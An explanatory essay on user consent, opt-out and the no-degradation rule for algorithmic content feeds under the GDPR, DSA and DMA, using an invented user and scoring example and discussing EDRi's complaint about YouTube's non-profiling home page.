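# User consent, opt-out and control in AI-driven content feeds, and the rule that refusing must not worsen the service

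## How feeds are curated and what a user can refuse

Recommender systems are programs that select and order the items a person sees on a social network, a video app, a shop or a news site. Most depend on the provider recording what each person watches, skips, clicks and buys, which the software uses to estimate what that person will respond to next. Vicinanza points out in *User Autonomy and Algorithmic Recommendations under the Digital Services Act* that Facebook showed posts newest first until 2009, and that Twitter ran for ten years before it introduced algorithmic filtering.

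European Union law now lets people refuse parts of this arrangement, and in some cases forbids the provider from giving them a worse service because they refused. But good recommendations often depend on the data that people withhold when they refuse. How much this matters depends on exactly what a person refuses, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

### One request, from tap to log

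Suppose a user opens a short-video app. The app sends the company's servers a request, along with attributes of the user's account and facts about the context. In the system described in *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025), the servers then narrow a pool of candidate videos in stages, and a final model on the phone reorders the remaining videos just before they appear.

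A large app holds far too many videos to examine each one closely for every request, so a fast retrieval step first picks a small set of candidates, and a slower, more thorough model scores only those. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) describes this process. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published the code of its main feed with a description of each step. The feed's candidates come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from the rest of the network, where a model searches for posts similar to those the user has engaged with before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors, posts containing muted keywords and posts the user has already seen.

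Prediction comes next. X's model takes the user's engagement history and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. They include liking, replying, sharing and lingering on the post, but also muting or blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = (weight₁ × probability of action₁) + (weight₂ × probability of action₂) + …

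Actions the company wants have positive weights, and actions such as blocking and reporting have negative ones. TikTok has used a formula with the same structure. Gizmodo reproduced a version of it from an internal document that the New York Times had obtained. That version, described in the document as "highly simplified", has terms for likes, comments, playing time and plays.

In this example, two candidates for Lena's feed remain after filtering, a three-minute tutorial on baking bread and a twenty-second prank clip. The numbers below are invented. Each cell shows the predicted probability, then that probability times the weight.

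| Predicted action | Weight | Bread tutorial | Prank clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 2 | 0.30 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 1.40 |
| Likes | 1 | 0.12 → 0.12 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Shares | 5 | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.05 |
| Taps "not interested" | −10 | 0.01 → −0.10 | 0.04 → −0.40 |
| **Score** | | **0.82** | **1.10** |

The prank clip ranks first. If the company lowers the weight on watching to the end from 2 to 1, the tutorial scores 0.52 and the clip 0.40, so the tutorial ranks first even though nothing about Lena has changed. The probabilities come from her data, but the weights are a business decision, and companies revise them often. For this reason, Twitter kept its weights in a file separate from the main code when it published them in 2023. It had already updated them once by the time Arvind Narayanan wrote *Twitter showed us its algorithm* for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

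So a high score does not necessarily mean a satisfied user. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, 2025), written by an engineer at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, states that "no single ground-truth signal can fully capture user satisfaction". Yet its headline result is a 1.39% rise in the time people spent in the app. Anyone who claims that a feed without personal data is worse has to decide whether to measure by Lena's satisfaction or by the company's targets.

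The last step is logging. When Lena watches the prank clip halfway and swipes on, the provider stores that. It may also store what she ignored. The feed system in *UNIQUE* (2026) keeps the 100 items it most recently showed each user, including those the user did not click, as evidence of both likes and dislikes. These behavioural signals, recorded actions from which a system infers preferences, feed the next round of predictions. They also train the model that serves everyone else. *PROMISE* (2026) describes continuous training at Kuaishou on logs of about 50 billion interactions a day, from more than 400 million daily users. So Lena could withdraw her data and still get recommendations from a system that has learned a great deal from other people.

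### The same two videos without Lena's data

Without any information about Lena, the company cannot estimate the probabilities in the table, so it needs another rule for ordering her feed.

One rule is to put the newest items first. If the tutorial went up this morning and the clip three days ago, the tutorial ranks higher. This works well when something else has already narrowed the pool, such as a list of accounts that Lena has chosen to follow. If a large video app applied it to everything, she would get a stream of whatever strangers uploaded in the last few seconds. The other obvious rule is to rank by popularity. The clip has two million views and the tutorial has forty thousand, so the clip would rank higher for Lena and everyone else.

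A provider can improve on raw view counts without learning anything about Lena. It could keep the scoring formula but use averages across all viewers, such as the percentage who finish a video, share it or tap "not interested". Everyone would get the same list, but videos that people finish would rank higher and videos that annoy them would rank lower.

Much of the rest of the pipeline also still works after a user opts out. X's filters for duplicates, spam, violence and deleted posts require no information about the viewer, and the filters for blocked authors and muted words require only what the viewer has told the service. The filter that drops posts a person has already seen is a harder case because it requires a record of what the app has shown her, even if nobody uses that record to work out what she likes.

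### Curation, personalisation and profiling

Much of the argument about refusal depends on distinguishing "consent", "opt-out" and "control", which people often use interchangeably.

Curation is the broadest term and covers any selection and ordering of content for a user, with or without personal data. Personalisation is curation that differs between users because of what the provider knows or infers about them. A worldwide "most popular" list is curated, because someone decided to rank items by views and chose how many days of views to count, but it is not personalised, because every user gets the same list.

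The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, requires an organisation to have a legal ground, such as a person's valid consent, before it processes data about them. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include analysing or predicting someone's preferences, interests and behaviour. The estimate that Lena has a 0.70 chance of finishing the prank clip is such a prediction.

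A chronological feed of followed accounts is personalised in the plain sense, since Lena and her neighbour follow different people and so see different posts. But Lena chose those accounts herself, and sorting their posts by time doesn't involve evaluating her. This makes it a non-profiling feed, meaning one that the provider orders without profiling. The "most popular" list is also a non-profiling feed.

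A tab's label does not show whether its feed uses profiling. *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* (Pershan and McCrosky, 2023) reports that when TikTok announced in 2023 that European users could turn personalisation off, it said its Following feed would then show the same creators in chronological order "rather than based on the viewer's profile". The feed would no longer involve profiling because it would rank posts by time instead of by the user's predicted reactions.

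With personalisation off, TikTok's main feed shows popular videos from the user's area and from around the world, so viewers in Lisbon and Helsinki may see different lists. This is a limited form of personalisation, but it is hard to call it profiling if the app only reads a coarse location and a language setting and looks up the matching list. The GDPR definition of profiling does mention location, however, and an app that predicted where someone lives from their movements would be profiling them.

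Even sparse data can reveal traits that users haven't disclosed. Pershan and McCrosky imagine a system that stores only the length of its users' hair and finds that short-haired people click on a certain advertisement. It starts showing the advertisement mostly to men, though it has no record of anyone's gender. A list of followed accounts could similarly reveal ethnicity if people tend to follow others of their own background. A feed that only sorts by time does not make that inference, but the provider still stores the list from which someone could make it.

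### What Article 38 requires

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", dominant companies such as Meta that the European Commission designates. They need a user's consent before combining personal data from different services, and they must offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative to users who refuse. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms more broadly, with rules on deceptive interfaces (Article 25) and access to recommendation settings (Article 27(3)). Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

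Article 38 of the DSA, one of those heavier duties, requires these providers to offer "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that is "not based on profiling" as the GDPR defines it. Prighter's *Due Diligence Obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the final wording. The duty applies to each recommender system separately, and a single app may contain several. Meta's 2023 plans accordingly covered Stories, Reels and Search on Facebook and Instagram, with an option for search results based only on the words typed.

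Article 38 sets no standard for how good the alternative has to be. Amazon challenged it in court, arguing among other things that customers would no longer easily find the products most likely to interest them. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court answered that Article 38 cannot harm consumers, since anyone dissatisfied with the unprofiled recommendations can switch back. The court also noted that providers remain free to present products as they like within the non-profiling option. This is a sound answer to Amazon, but it is less comforting for someone who objects to profiling, because the remedy for a poor alternative is to accept profiling.

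That freedom has produced very uneven results. Sitra (2024), a Finnish public innovation fund, tested the alternatives on the big platforms two months after the DSA became fully applicable. It gave LinkedIn's, which shows the newest posts from a person's contacts, five out of five for usability. Snapchat's, which mixed friends' posts with unfiltered material from strangers, got one out of five. Sitra called it effectively unusable but judged that it probably met the legal requirement. These are one organisation's ratings, and the apps may have changed since. Still, missing data cannot explain the whole gap, because Snapchat can sort friends' posts by time as easily as LinkedIn can sort contacts' posts.

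### Four things a person may refuse

Lena might object to a service collecting data about her, using that data to rank her feed, selecting content by algorithm, or including features that prolong use. One switch rarely covers all of these, and a person who objects to one may accept the others.

In practice, the most common separation is between collecting data and using it. Sitra warned in its instructions that switching off recommendations on these platforms does not stop the companies from collecting data on behaviour or from profiling. Lena would see a chronological feed while the provider kept adding to its log of her behaviour. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, objects to this in *GDPR and DSA how they interact* (2025). It thinks that while a non-profiling option is on, the provider should not go on collecting and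 processing personal data to profile the user for future recommendations. If providers followed this, refusing use would also stop much of the collection, though not all of it, since a provider may keep a log for other purposes, such as security. Lena could also refuse collection but allow use, by asking the provider to record nothing more from today while still letting it rank her feed by what it learned last year.

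Refusing selection by algorithm is hard to define. The DSA defines a recommender system as a "fully or partially automated system" that suggests information or determines its order or prominence, and software that sorts posts by time fits that description. No feed of any size is free of algorithms in this sense. People who want to "turn off the algorithm" usually mean that they do not want the company choosing for them, whether by predicted reactions or by anything else. A "most popular" list would satisfy someone who objects only to profiling, but not someone who wants to see what her friends posted, in order, with nothing added. A person may also insist on strict time order without minding the company recording what she reads.

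Features that prolong use are a separate matter from profiling. In guidelines published for consultation, the EDPB (2025) lists infinite scrolling and autoplay, which starts the next video unasked, among the designs that may cause addictive behaviour. It adds that such designs may need personal data as input, so some may work without it. Autoplay can run through a chronological list as well as a personalised one. On YouTube, Sitra found that the algorithm always picked the suggestions that follow a video, even for people who browsed their subscriptions in time order, and it advised them to turn autoplay off as a further step. Lena may like her recommendations and allow the data collection behind them, but still want the app to stop when a video ends. Article 38 does not give her that choice, because a provider can offer a feed without profiling and leave autoplay running on it.

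## When agreeing to personalisation counts as consent

If Lena's video app asks to personalise her feed and she taps "Agree", that tap counts as consent only if it meets the definition in Article 4(11) of the GDPR. Consent must be a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The data subject is the person the data describe, in this case Lena. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain how Europe's data protection authorities interpret each condition. If any condition is not met, the consent is invalid and any processing that relies on it is unlawful.

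### The four conditions in a feed

Consent is freely given only if users have a real choice. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a photo-editing app that won't run unless users switch on location tracking, which the company also wants for advertising. The app doesn't need their location to edit photos, so their consent is not freely given. The same would be true of a video app that stayed locked until users let it use their viewing history for advertising.

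Consent is specific if it covers a stated purpose. The EDPB describes a cable TV network that has its subscribers' consent to suggest films based on what they watch. If the network later wants to let other companies use the same viewing habits to target advertisements, it has to ask again. The purpose also has to be definite, and the authorities have long held that "improving users' experience" is usually too vague.

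For Lena's consent to be informed, she must know at least who is asking for it, what each use of the data is for, what kinds of data the company will collect, and that she can withdraw her consent. A company that runs a feed must therefore tell her that it records what she watches and skips and uses this to predict what she will watch next. It can't disclose this only in its general terms and conditions.

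Unambiguous consent requires a deliberate act. Pre-ticked boxes therefore do not count, and neither does scrolling. A banner reading "by continuing to scroll, you agree" does not establish consent in an app that people operate by swiping, because they would swipe anyway. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does accept a swipe as consent if the screen makes clear that swiping a specific bar means agreeing to a specific request.

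### Silence, terms of service and other legal grounds

Many feeds are personalised from the start and offer a switch to turn this off. Leaving the switch alone is not consent under the GDPR, because the EDPB rejects any arrangement where a person must act to prevent agreement. Offering the non-profiling option that Article 38 of the DSA requires therefore doesn't establish that everyone who stays on the default feed has agreed to profiling. In the United States, many privacy laws treat a failure to opt out as agreement. Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that this failure shows only "people's inertia and inattention".

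Accepting the terms of service doesn't count as consent either. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a person cannot consent to data processing by the same action that accepts a contract. One reason is that hardly anyone reads the contract. Solove cites a study by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler in which making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by 1%. Clifford, Graef and Valcke observe in *Pre-formulated Declarations of Data Subject Consent* that people often still face take-it-or-leave-it offers, although the GDPR arguably no longer allows access to a service to depend on consent.

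A platform may also claim that it doesn't need consent, which is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data. Two of the others could plausibly apply to a feed. The first is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the user. D'Amico (2024), in *The DMA's Consent Moment and its Relationship with the GDPR*, reports that the EDPB accepts this ground where personalisation is an intrinsic and expected part of the service, but not where its aim is to increase engagement. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the EU's Court of Justice found that personalised content did not appear necessary for offering a social network.

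The other ground is the company's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the user's interests and reasonable expectations. In the same judgment, the court held that users' interests outweigh Meta's interest in personalised advertising to fund its service. Ranking a feed is less intrusive than advertising in some respects, since users come to the app for the feed, so a company could argue that its interest in ranking outweighs users' interests.

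This limits arguments from consent. A platform with a sound claim to another legal ground for using Lena's data doesn't need her agreement, so it doesn't matter on that ground whether she agreed freely. But the platform has to choose its ground before it collects the data. If a company asks for consent and then has problems with it, the EDPB forbids the company from claiming that it had been relying on legitimate interests.

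### From free consent to a service that is no worse

For platforms that do rely on consent, a short argument leads to the no-degradation requirement, the rule that refusing a permission must not make the service worse, beyond any exception the rule allows:

1. Consent must be free.
2. Consent is not free if refusing it brings a detriment, meaning a disadvantage that a person suffers because they refused or withdrew consent.
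3. A worse service is a detriment.
4. So a platform that relies on consent may not worsen the service for people who refuse.

The opening premise comes from Article 4(11). The link between freedom and detriment comes from Recital 42, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, under which consent is not free if the person is "unable to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment". Recitals explain the intent behind the binding articles and are not rules, but Article 7(4) supports the same link. Anyone judging whether consent is free must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a service conditional on consent to processing that the service doesn't need. Recital 43 adds a presumption that such consent is not free.

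The strength of this presumption is disputed. The EDPB thinks exceptions will be "highly exceptional" and puts the burden of proof on the company. D'Amico stresses that the wording does not impose a ban, and gives the example of *Planet49*, a case about an online lottery that people entered by handing over personal information. The Advocate General, who advises the court, saw no problem, because providing the data was the main thing participants had to do in exchange for a chance to win. A video platform could similarly argue that users provide data in exchange for its feed. The EDPB rejects this argument on the ground that consent to processing personal data cannot be what a user gives in return under a contract.

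Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company can help to show that consent was free by showing that people can withdraw it without the service "being downgraded to the detriment of the user". The EDPB also requires companies to let people withdraw consent "without lowering service levels".

The EDPB gives two examples of what happens when a user withdraws consent. In the first, a lifestyle app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which it does not need in order to work. When a user withdraws her permission, the app works only to a limited extent. The EDPB calls this a detriment, which means her consent was never valid and the company has to delete all the movement data it collected. In the second, a fashion retailer sends subscribers a newsletter with general discounts and asks to tailor the offers to their shopping history. A subscriber who withdraws consent goes back to the general discounts.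 The EDPB does not consider this a detriment, because she has lost only a "permissible incentive".

Another EDPB example is closer to a feed. A company needs a customer's prescription to make ski goggles fitted to her eyesight, but it also sells a range with standard correction. The EDPB accepts that her consent can be free, because she can buy the standard pair without sharing her prescription.

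So the premise that a worse service is a detriment has an exception. If Lena refuses profiling and loses the predictions made from her data, she is like the newsletter subscriber. If she also loses search or subtitles, which work without her viewing history, she is like the user of the lifestyle app. The newsletter comparison is imperfect, though, because tailored discounts were an extra to a newsletter people had already signed up for, while on many video apps the personalised feed is most of what the company offers.

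### Is "agree, or lose recommendations" a threat?

A penalty for refusing seems to make consent unfree because it turns a request into a threat, and people who give in to threats do not choose freely. Philosophers have worked on this idea since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes it, one party coerces another by announcing a consequence that makes some action less attractive. The announcement must be credible, and the other party must refrain from the action at least partly to avoid the consequence.

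Ordinary offers have the same structure as threats. A travel agent who says "no payment, no holiday" also attaches an unwelcome consequence to a refusal. The usual way to tell the two apart is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the situation she would otherwise be in. A threat would leave her worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not. A customer who refuses to pay the travel agent is where she was before, while someone who refuses to hand her money to a gunman gets shot.

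Nozick saw that "otherwise" is ambiguous. In his best-known case, a slave owner who beats a man every day proposes to spare him tomorrow if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen, since nobody should be beating the man. Nozick let the recipient's preference between the two baselines decide, which makes the proposal a threat. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book shaped later work, compares the outcome with how well off the recipient ought to be, which often means asking whether the proposal would violate her rights.

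On the predictive baseline, whether Lena faces a threat or an offer depends on what she is used to. She has had a personalised feed for three years and expects to have it tomorrow, so "agree, or lose recommendations" is a threat to make her worse off. Her neighbour installed the app this morning and has no recommendations to lose, so for him the same condition is an offer. The company could even turn the threat to Lena into an offer by moving everyone to a non-profiling feed for a few months before asking. It is hard to believe that this would change whether her consent is valid.

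On the moral baseline, whether a company coerces a user depends on what it owes them. If it owes them nothing, even "agree, or we close your account" is an offer. In *What Makes Personal Data Processing by Social Networking Services Permissible?*, Wolmarans and Voorhoeve discuss Grindr, a dating app that gave access only to people who accepted extensive onward sale of their data. They object to the terms but do not think Grindr coerced anyone, because people who went without the app were no worse off than they had a right to be.

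Suppose instead that Lena is entitled to a competently run feed that doesn't use data she has declined to share. Losing predictions about her then leaves her at that baseline, since the company may not make them without her permission. So "agree, or lose recommendations" is an offer, but "agree, or lose recommendations and search" is a threat. This matches the EDPB's distinction between the newsletter and the lifestyle app.

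But the moral baseline cannot be used to prove that platforms owe refusers an undiminished service, because drawing the baseline requires first settling what platforms owe. Kiener, in *Coercion*, lists circularity among the standard objections to moralised accounts of this kind. The philosophy helps show where the disagreement lies, but any entitlement to an undiminished service has to come from legislation or from an argument about fairness.

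Wertheimer's account also counts against the claim that any detriment makes consent unfree. He holds that a threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice except to give in. Few people are in that position when a video app threatens to take away their recommendations, or even their subtitles. Someone who accepts this view could grant that Lena suffers a real detriment by refusing and still hold that her consent was valid.

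The GDPR's test is stricter than this, for good reason. A platform puts the same question to millions of people and decides what they lose by refusing. A nuisance too small to override any one person's will can still lead a large share of them to agree, and it costs the company almost nothing. A rule against detriment prevents this without anyone having to show that Lena in particular had no choice.

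### Hard cases

Suppose a single button covers ranking Lena's feed, targeting advertisements and sharing her data with the company's other apps, but she wants only the ranking. Under Recital 43, her consent is presumed not to be free if she cannot consent to each use separately where that would be appropriate. The EDPB's guidelines apply this rule to a retailer that asks for a single consent to send marketing emails and share customers' details within its corporate group, and they conclude that the consent is invalid.

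Bundling can also cost Lena her recommendations when she refuses only the advertising, even though the company still has everything it needs to recommend videos. Deciding how finely to divide purposes is harder. The EDPB lets one consent cover several operations that serve the same purpose, so the company can ask once for permission to record what Lena watches and predict what she will watch next. Using her history to train the model that ranks other people's feeds is less clearly part of the purpose she agreed to.

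If Lena's friends and favourite creators are all on one dominant platform, she has no real substitute for it. Wolters Kluwer's *Freedom, Power, and Contestability* recounts the Meta judgment, in which the Court of Justice held that a dominant position does not by itself prevent users from validly consenting, but can leave them unable to refuse without detriment. Users must be able to refuse particular data-processing operations that the contract doesn't need and still use the service. The company must therefore offer them an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee. The DMA has a similar rule for gatekeepers.

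The EDPB goes further, saying that a company cannot defend its terms by pointing to a rival's equivalent service, even in a competitive market, because Lena's freedom would then depend on what other firms offer and whether she finds their services equivalent.

Dominance also complicates the verdict that a free service can only make offers. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers starvation wages to a destitute islander while preventing anyone from building boats. The wages are better than destitution, but Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because the employer is blocking access to something better. By the same reasoning, a platform that blocked outside apps from showing its posts in time order could not fairly present its personalised feed as just an improvement on having nothing. A platform that is merely large and popular has not blocked an alternative, so Zimmerman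 would say at most that it may be exploiting its position.

Lena can understand that the app records which videos she finishes, but she can't foresee what the system will infer from that. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve cite research on a large sample in which liking the television series *Desperate Housewives* on Facebook was indicative of being gay. They think it is nearly impossible for users to estimate the consequences of sharing data, partly because each new piece of information makes the existing pieces more revealing.

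A company can meet the EDPB's minimum list for informed consent by naming the kinds of data and the purpose, without forecasting every inference. Lena's consent may therefore be informed in law even if she has little idea what the model can infer about her. A clearly limited purpose helps more here than a longer explanation. If she agrees to let the company use her data only to choose the order of her videos, she doesn't need to predict every pattern it might find, as long as the company keeps to that purpose.

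The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent, but the EDPB says consent lapses if the processing operations "change or evolve considerably", and it recommends asking again at suitable intervals. Kuaishou trains its model continuously, so a fresh request for every update would be unreasonable. A new purpose or a new source of data, such as purchases on other sites, clearly calls for one. The harder case is a much stronger model that uses the same data for the same purpose but infers far more from it, because users could not have had those inferences in mind when they consented. Whether such a change counts as "considerable" is a matter of judgment, and a company that benefits from the change is badly placed to make that judgment.

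### Whether consent at this scale is a fiction

Solove thinks these problems can't be fixed. He says people don't read privacy notices and couldn't read them all, citing an estimate that it would take 76 days to read every notice an average person encounters in a year. Shorter notices leave out what matters. Terms can also change at any time, so people who accept them are agreeing to changes they haven't seen. He considers the European opt-in better than the American opt-out but thinks it fails too, because thousands of organisations ask for consent and even experts can't fully understand what algorithms will do with the answers. He concludes that most privacy consent is a fiction that gives companies legitimacy they haven't earned.

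He would keep consent, because some people gladly trade data for a service, and a government that decided every case in advance would override their choice. He proposes "murky consent", a weak permission that regulators can readily strike down. Companies relying on it would have a duty to obtain consent appropriately, not thwart people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and not create unreasonable risk.

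One reply is that consent can be repaired, and the EU's legislators took this view when they drafted the DMA. According to D'Amico, the rapporteur wanted an outright ban on gatekeepers combining personal data because informed consent was "virtually unachievable", but the final text kept consent and made the conditions stricter. European law also gives consent less power than Solove's critique might suggest, which already takes it some way towards murky consent. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court of Justice found that using all the personal data a social network holds for advertising, without distinction, was a serious interference with users' rights. According to Wolters Kluwer, this means that a company with valid consent must still limit itself to the data it needs.

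Feeds may also be an easier case for consent than most. Lena sees the results of personalisation every day and can compare them with the alternative if the app lets her switch. Few people can do that with a data broker they have never heard of. But she can judge only the quality of her recommendations. She cannot see what the company has inferred about her or who else has received it, so the objection that consent is a fiction still applies to inferring and sharing her data.

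Wolmarans and Voorhoeve accept much of the diagnosis but draw a different conclusion. They argue that full understanding is the wrong standard, because ensuring it would take something like an exam, which would waste everyone's time and shut out people with less education. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they hold that the exchange is permissible when users have sufficiently valuable options, given how people actually choose. A recovering gambler who never changes a default that brings him casino advertisements has been badly served, however clear the notice was. Whether the options are good enough depends partly on what improving them would cost the company, though they give users' interests extra weight because users are the weaker party.

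This justifies the no-degradation requirement even if people's consent is not fully free or informed. If many people will tap a button without much thought, it matters a great deal that both choices give them a decent service. It also supplies the entitlement that the moral baseline lacked. Lena is entitled to any improvement in the refusal option that the company could make at reasonable cost, but not to predictions that it cannot make without her data.

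## What counts as a worse service for those who refuse

If Lena refuses to let a company use her data, it will often rank videos less well for her, and no rule can change that. Anyone applying the no-degradation requirement therefore has to decide which losses count against the company. People can read the requirement in at least three ways, which lead to different verdicts on the same app.

### Three readings of the requirement

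Suppose Lena refuses profiling and her neighbour accepts it. On an equal-quality reading of the rule, the company must serve both equally well. No justification for giving Lena a worse service would be accepted, but the requirement may be impossible to meet. If using Lena's data would improve her ranking, the company can close the gap only by finding something else that helps her just as much, or by giving her neighbour a worse feed.

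On a best-possible reading, the company must give Lena the best service it can without the data she has withheld. If it does that and her feed is still worse than her neighbour's, it has done nothing wrong.

The rule could be read as covering only functions. If Lena refuses, the company would then have to keep every function that works without her data, such as search, subtitles and downloads. The main advantage of this reading is that an inspector could check compliance with a list. But the list would not show how well the company orders her feed, so an app that kept every function and filled her feed with random uploads would pass.

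A company that meets the best-possible standard will normally keep these functions too, since taking subtitles away from someone who refused profiling makes the service worse than it has to be. The standard doesn't require the company to keep every function, though, because some aren't worth having. If Lena wants the app to stop when a video ends, she loses nothing when the company removes autoplay.

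### What the Digital Markets Act excuses

Article 5(2) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) requires gatekeepers to give users a specific choice and get their consent before using personal data in certain ways. These include combining data from one of the gatekeeper's main services with data from its other services or from outside companies, and using data from one service in another that it provides separately. The article doesn't cover the quality of the service for people who refuse.

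That standard comes from the recitals. Under Recital 36 in the Council of the EU's text, gatekeepers should offer a "less personalised but equivalent alternative" and should not make the service or some of its functions conditional on consent. Under Recital 37, the alternative should not be "different or of degraded quality" unless the degradation is "a direct consequence" of the gatekeeper being unable to process the data or sign the user in.

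This comes closest to the best-possible reading. Equal quality cannot be the standard, because the exception accepts that some people who refuse will get less. The functions reading has some support, since gatekeepers should tell users that refusing may make the offer less personalised but that "no functionalities will be suppressed". But the recital protects quality as well as functions, so keeping every function is not enough.

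A "direct consequence" has to mean a loss of quality that would have remained whatever the gatekeeper did. If the exception covered every loss that follows a refusal, it would excuse any service, however poor. Suppose a gatekeeper shows random uploads to everyone who refuses. It could say with some truth that quality fell because it lost their data, since it would otherwise have shown them something better. But the missing data don't explain why it chose random uploads over popular ones. Baker Botts' *EDPB and European Commission Issue Joint Guidelines*, a law firm's summary of draft official guidance, describes lower quality as acceptable only where it is "an inevitable result" of not processing the data.

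Lupacchini (2026), in *Assessing the Digital Markets Act's Effectiveness*, takes a similar view. She thinks the two versions must be functionally equivalent, with personalisation as the only difference, which rules out downgrading the alternative to make refusal unattractive. The recital goes further because it doesn't mention intent. A gatekeeper might neglect its alternative for years without planning to punish the people who use it, and still give them a worse service than the missing data make unavoidable.

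Unlike the recitals, Article 13(6) is binding. It forbids gatekeepers to degrade "the conditions or quality" of their main services for people who use their rights under Article 5, and it has no exception for missing data. The article is consistent with the recital if degrading a service means acting to make it worse, though read alone it might seem to require equal quality. On the first interpretation, a company that stops predicting what Lena likes because she refused hasn't degraded her service, since it is only doing what she asked.

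The bigger limitation is that these rules cover little of a feed. In draft guidelines, the EDPB and European Commission (2025) explain that Article 5(2) does not apply to data a service gets directly from a user's interactions with it, as long as the gatekeeper adds no personal data from elsewhere. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026 (Talus, 2026). So if Lena's app ranks her feed using only what she watches in that app, the DMA does not entitle her to an equivalent alternative, even if the company is a gatekeeper. She would have to rely on Article 38 of the DSA, which sets no standard of quality, and on the GDPR's rule against detriment, which helps only if the company depends on her consent.

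### Splitting the loss in two

Under the best-possible reading, Lena's loss from refusing has two parts. Unavoidable loss is the drop in quality that remains even when the provider does its best without the data she withholds. Avoidable loss is any further drop, which comes from the provider's design choices.

Total loss = unavoidable loss + avoidable loss

Suppose quality can be scored from 0 to 100. In this invented example, the app scores 80 with Lena's data. The best version the company could build without her data would score 70, but the version it offers scores 40.

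- Unavoidable loss = 80 − 70 = 10
- Avoidable loss = 70 − 40 = 30
- Total loss = 80 − 40 = 40

The company may tell Lena that her service is worse because she withheld her data, but that explains only a quarter of the 40-point loss. Under the equal-quality reading, the company would be responsible for all 40 points, and under the best-possible reading, for 30. Under the functions reading, it would be responsible only for the points lost to missing functions, which would be zero if it had kept every function and merely ordered the feed badly.

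The avoidable loss does not depend on how good the personalised feed is. If the company improves that feed from 80 to 90 and changes nothing else, the unavoidable loss rises to 20 and the avoidable loss stays at 30. A regulator can therefore look for avoidable loss by comparing the company's alternative with a better one, without measuring the personalised feed.

The best possible score depends on which data Lena withheld. Suppose she lets the app learn from what she watches there but refuses to let the company add her searches from its other services. The best possible score might then be 78. If the company responded by turning off all personalisation, even though she had refused only the use of her searches, its best non-profiling feed would score 70, and 8 points of her loss would be avoidable.

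"Best possible" also needs a limit on cost. Nobody would expect a large video company to hire editors in every town to choose videos by hand, even though this might well improve the feed for people who refuse profiling. A sensible standard is the best that a competent company could do at reasonable cost, which fits Wolmarans and Voorhoeve's view that what users are owed depends partly on what it would cost to provide. Many improvements are cheap. An app that already counts views can list its most-viewed videos, and one that already lets people follow creators can sort those creators' videos by date.

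The limit will move over time. If engineers find a cheap way to make good recommendations without personal data, some loss of quality that was unavoidable becomes avoidable. A company that doesn't adopt the method will then fall short, even though its service hasn't changed.

### YouTube's blank home page

In March 2026, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based digital rights association, complained about YouTube to the Belgian telecoms regulator. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) relies on the DSA, including Article 38, rather than the DMA's standard of equivalence, but it is still a useful test of the difference between avoidable and unavoidable loss. Its description of YouTube is a complainant's account, based on tests of the website and mobile apps in February 2026.

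EDRi found that people could get YouTube recommendations without profiling only if they switched off YouTube History, which records the videos they watch, and lost their existing history. This took at least five steps on the web and seven in the Android app, and none of the screens mentioned a non-profiling option. The home page then went blank, apart from a prompt to turn history back on, which took two clicks. The blank page and lost history affect the service people get after refusing, whereas the number of steps affects how hard it is to refuse.

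YouTube's blank page looks like an avoidable loss. YouTube can identify popular videos without consulting any one person's history, and EDRi suggests filling the page with the videos other users watched most in the past hour, day or week. EDRi points to PeerTube, an open-source video platform that has no profiling-based recommendations and lets people sort videos by newest, most popular or most liked.

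EDRi also notes that YouTube still shows recommendations beside a playing video after someone has switched history off. It sees this as clear evidence that YouTube can recommend without profiling, although it says only that these recommendations are "presumably" not based on profiling. Even if that is right, recommending videos on the home page is harder because there is no playing video for YouTube to match. A home page of popular videos might therefore be much less relevant than the list beside a video, but it would still give most people more than an empty screen does.

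Some people like the empty screen because they open YouTube to find a particular video and don't want suggestions. YouTube could keep it as one of several choices, but making it the only home page for people who refuse profiling is hard to reconcile with Article 38. EDRi argues that the home page has its own recommender system and lacks the required non-profiling option.

Whether Lena has to lose her watch history depends on what she meant to refuse. If she doesn't want YouTube to record what she watches, she has to lose the list, because the list is that record. If she objects only to YouTube using the record to choose videos for her, YouTube could keep the list and stop using it for that. EDRi asks for this separation and says tying the two together is not technically necessary.

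Google might reply that it has to stop recording to respect the refusal. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) give this argument some support, since they keep the board's view that collection for profiling should stop while the non-profiling option is on. But a list that lets Lena find last week's bread tutorial again has a different purpose, and YouTube could keep it at her request without profiling her.

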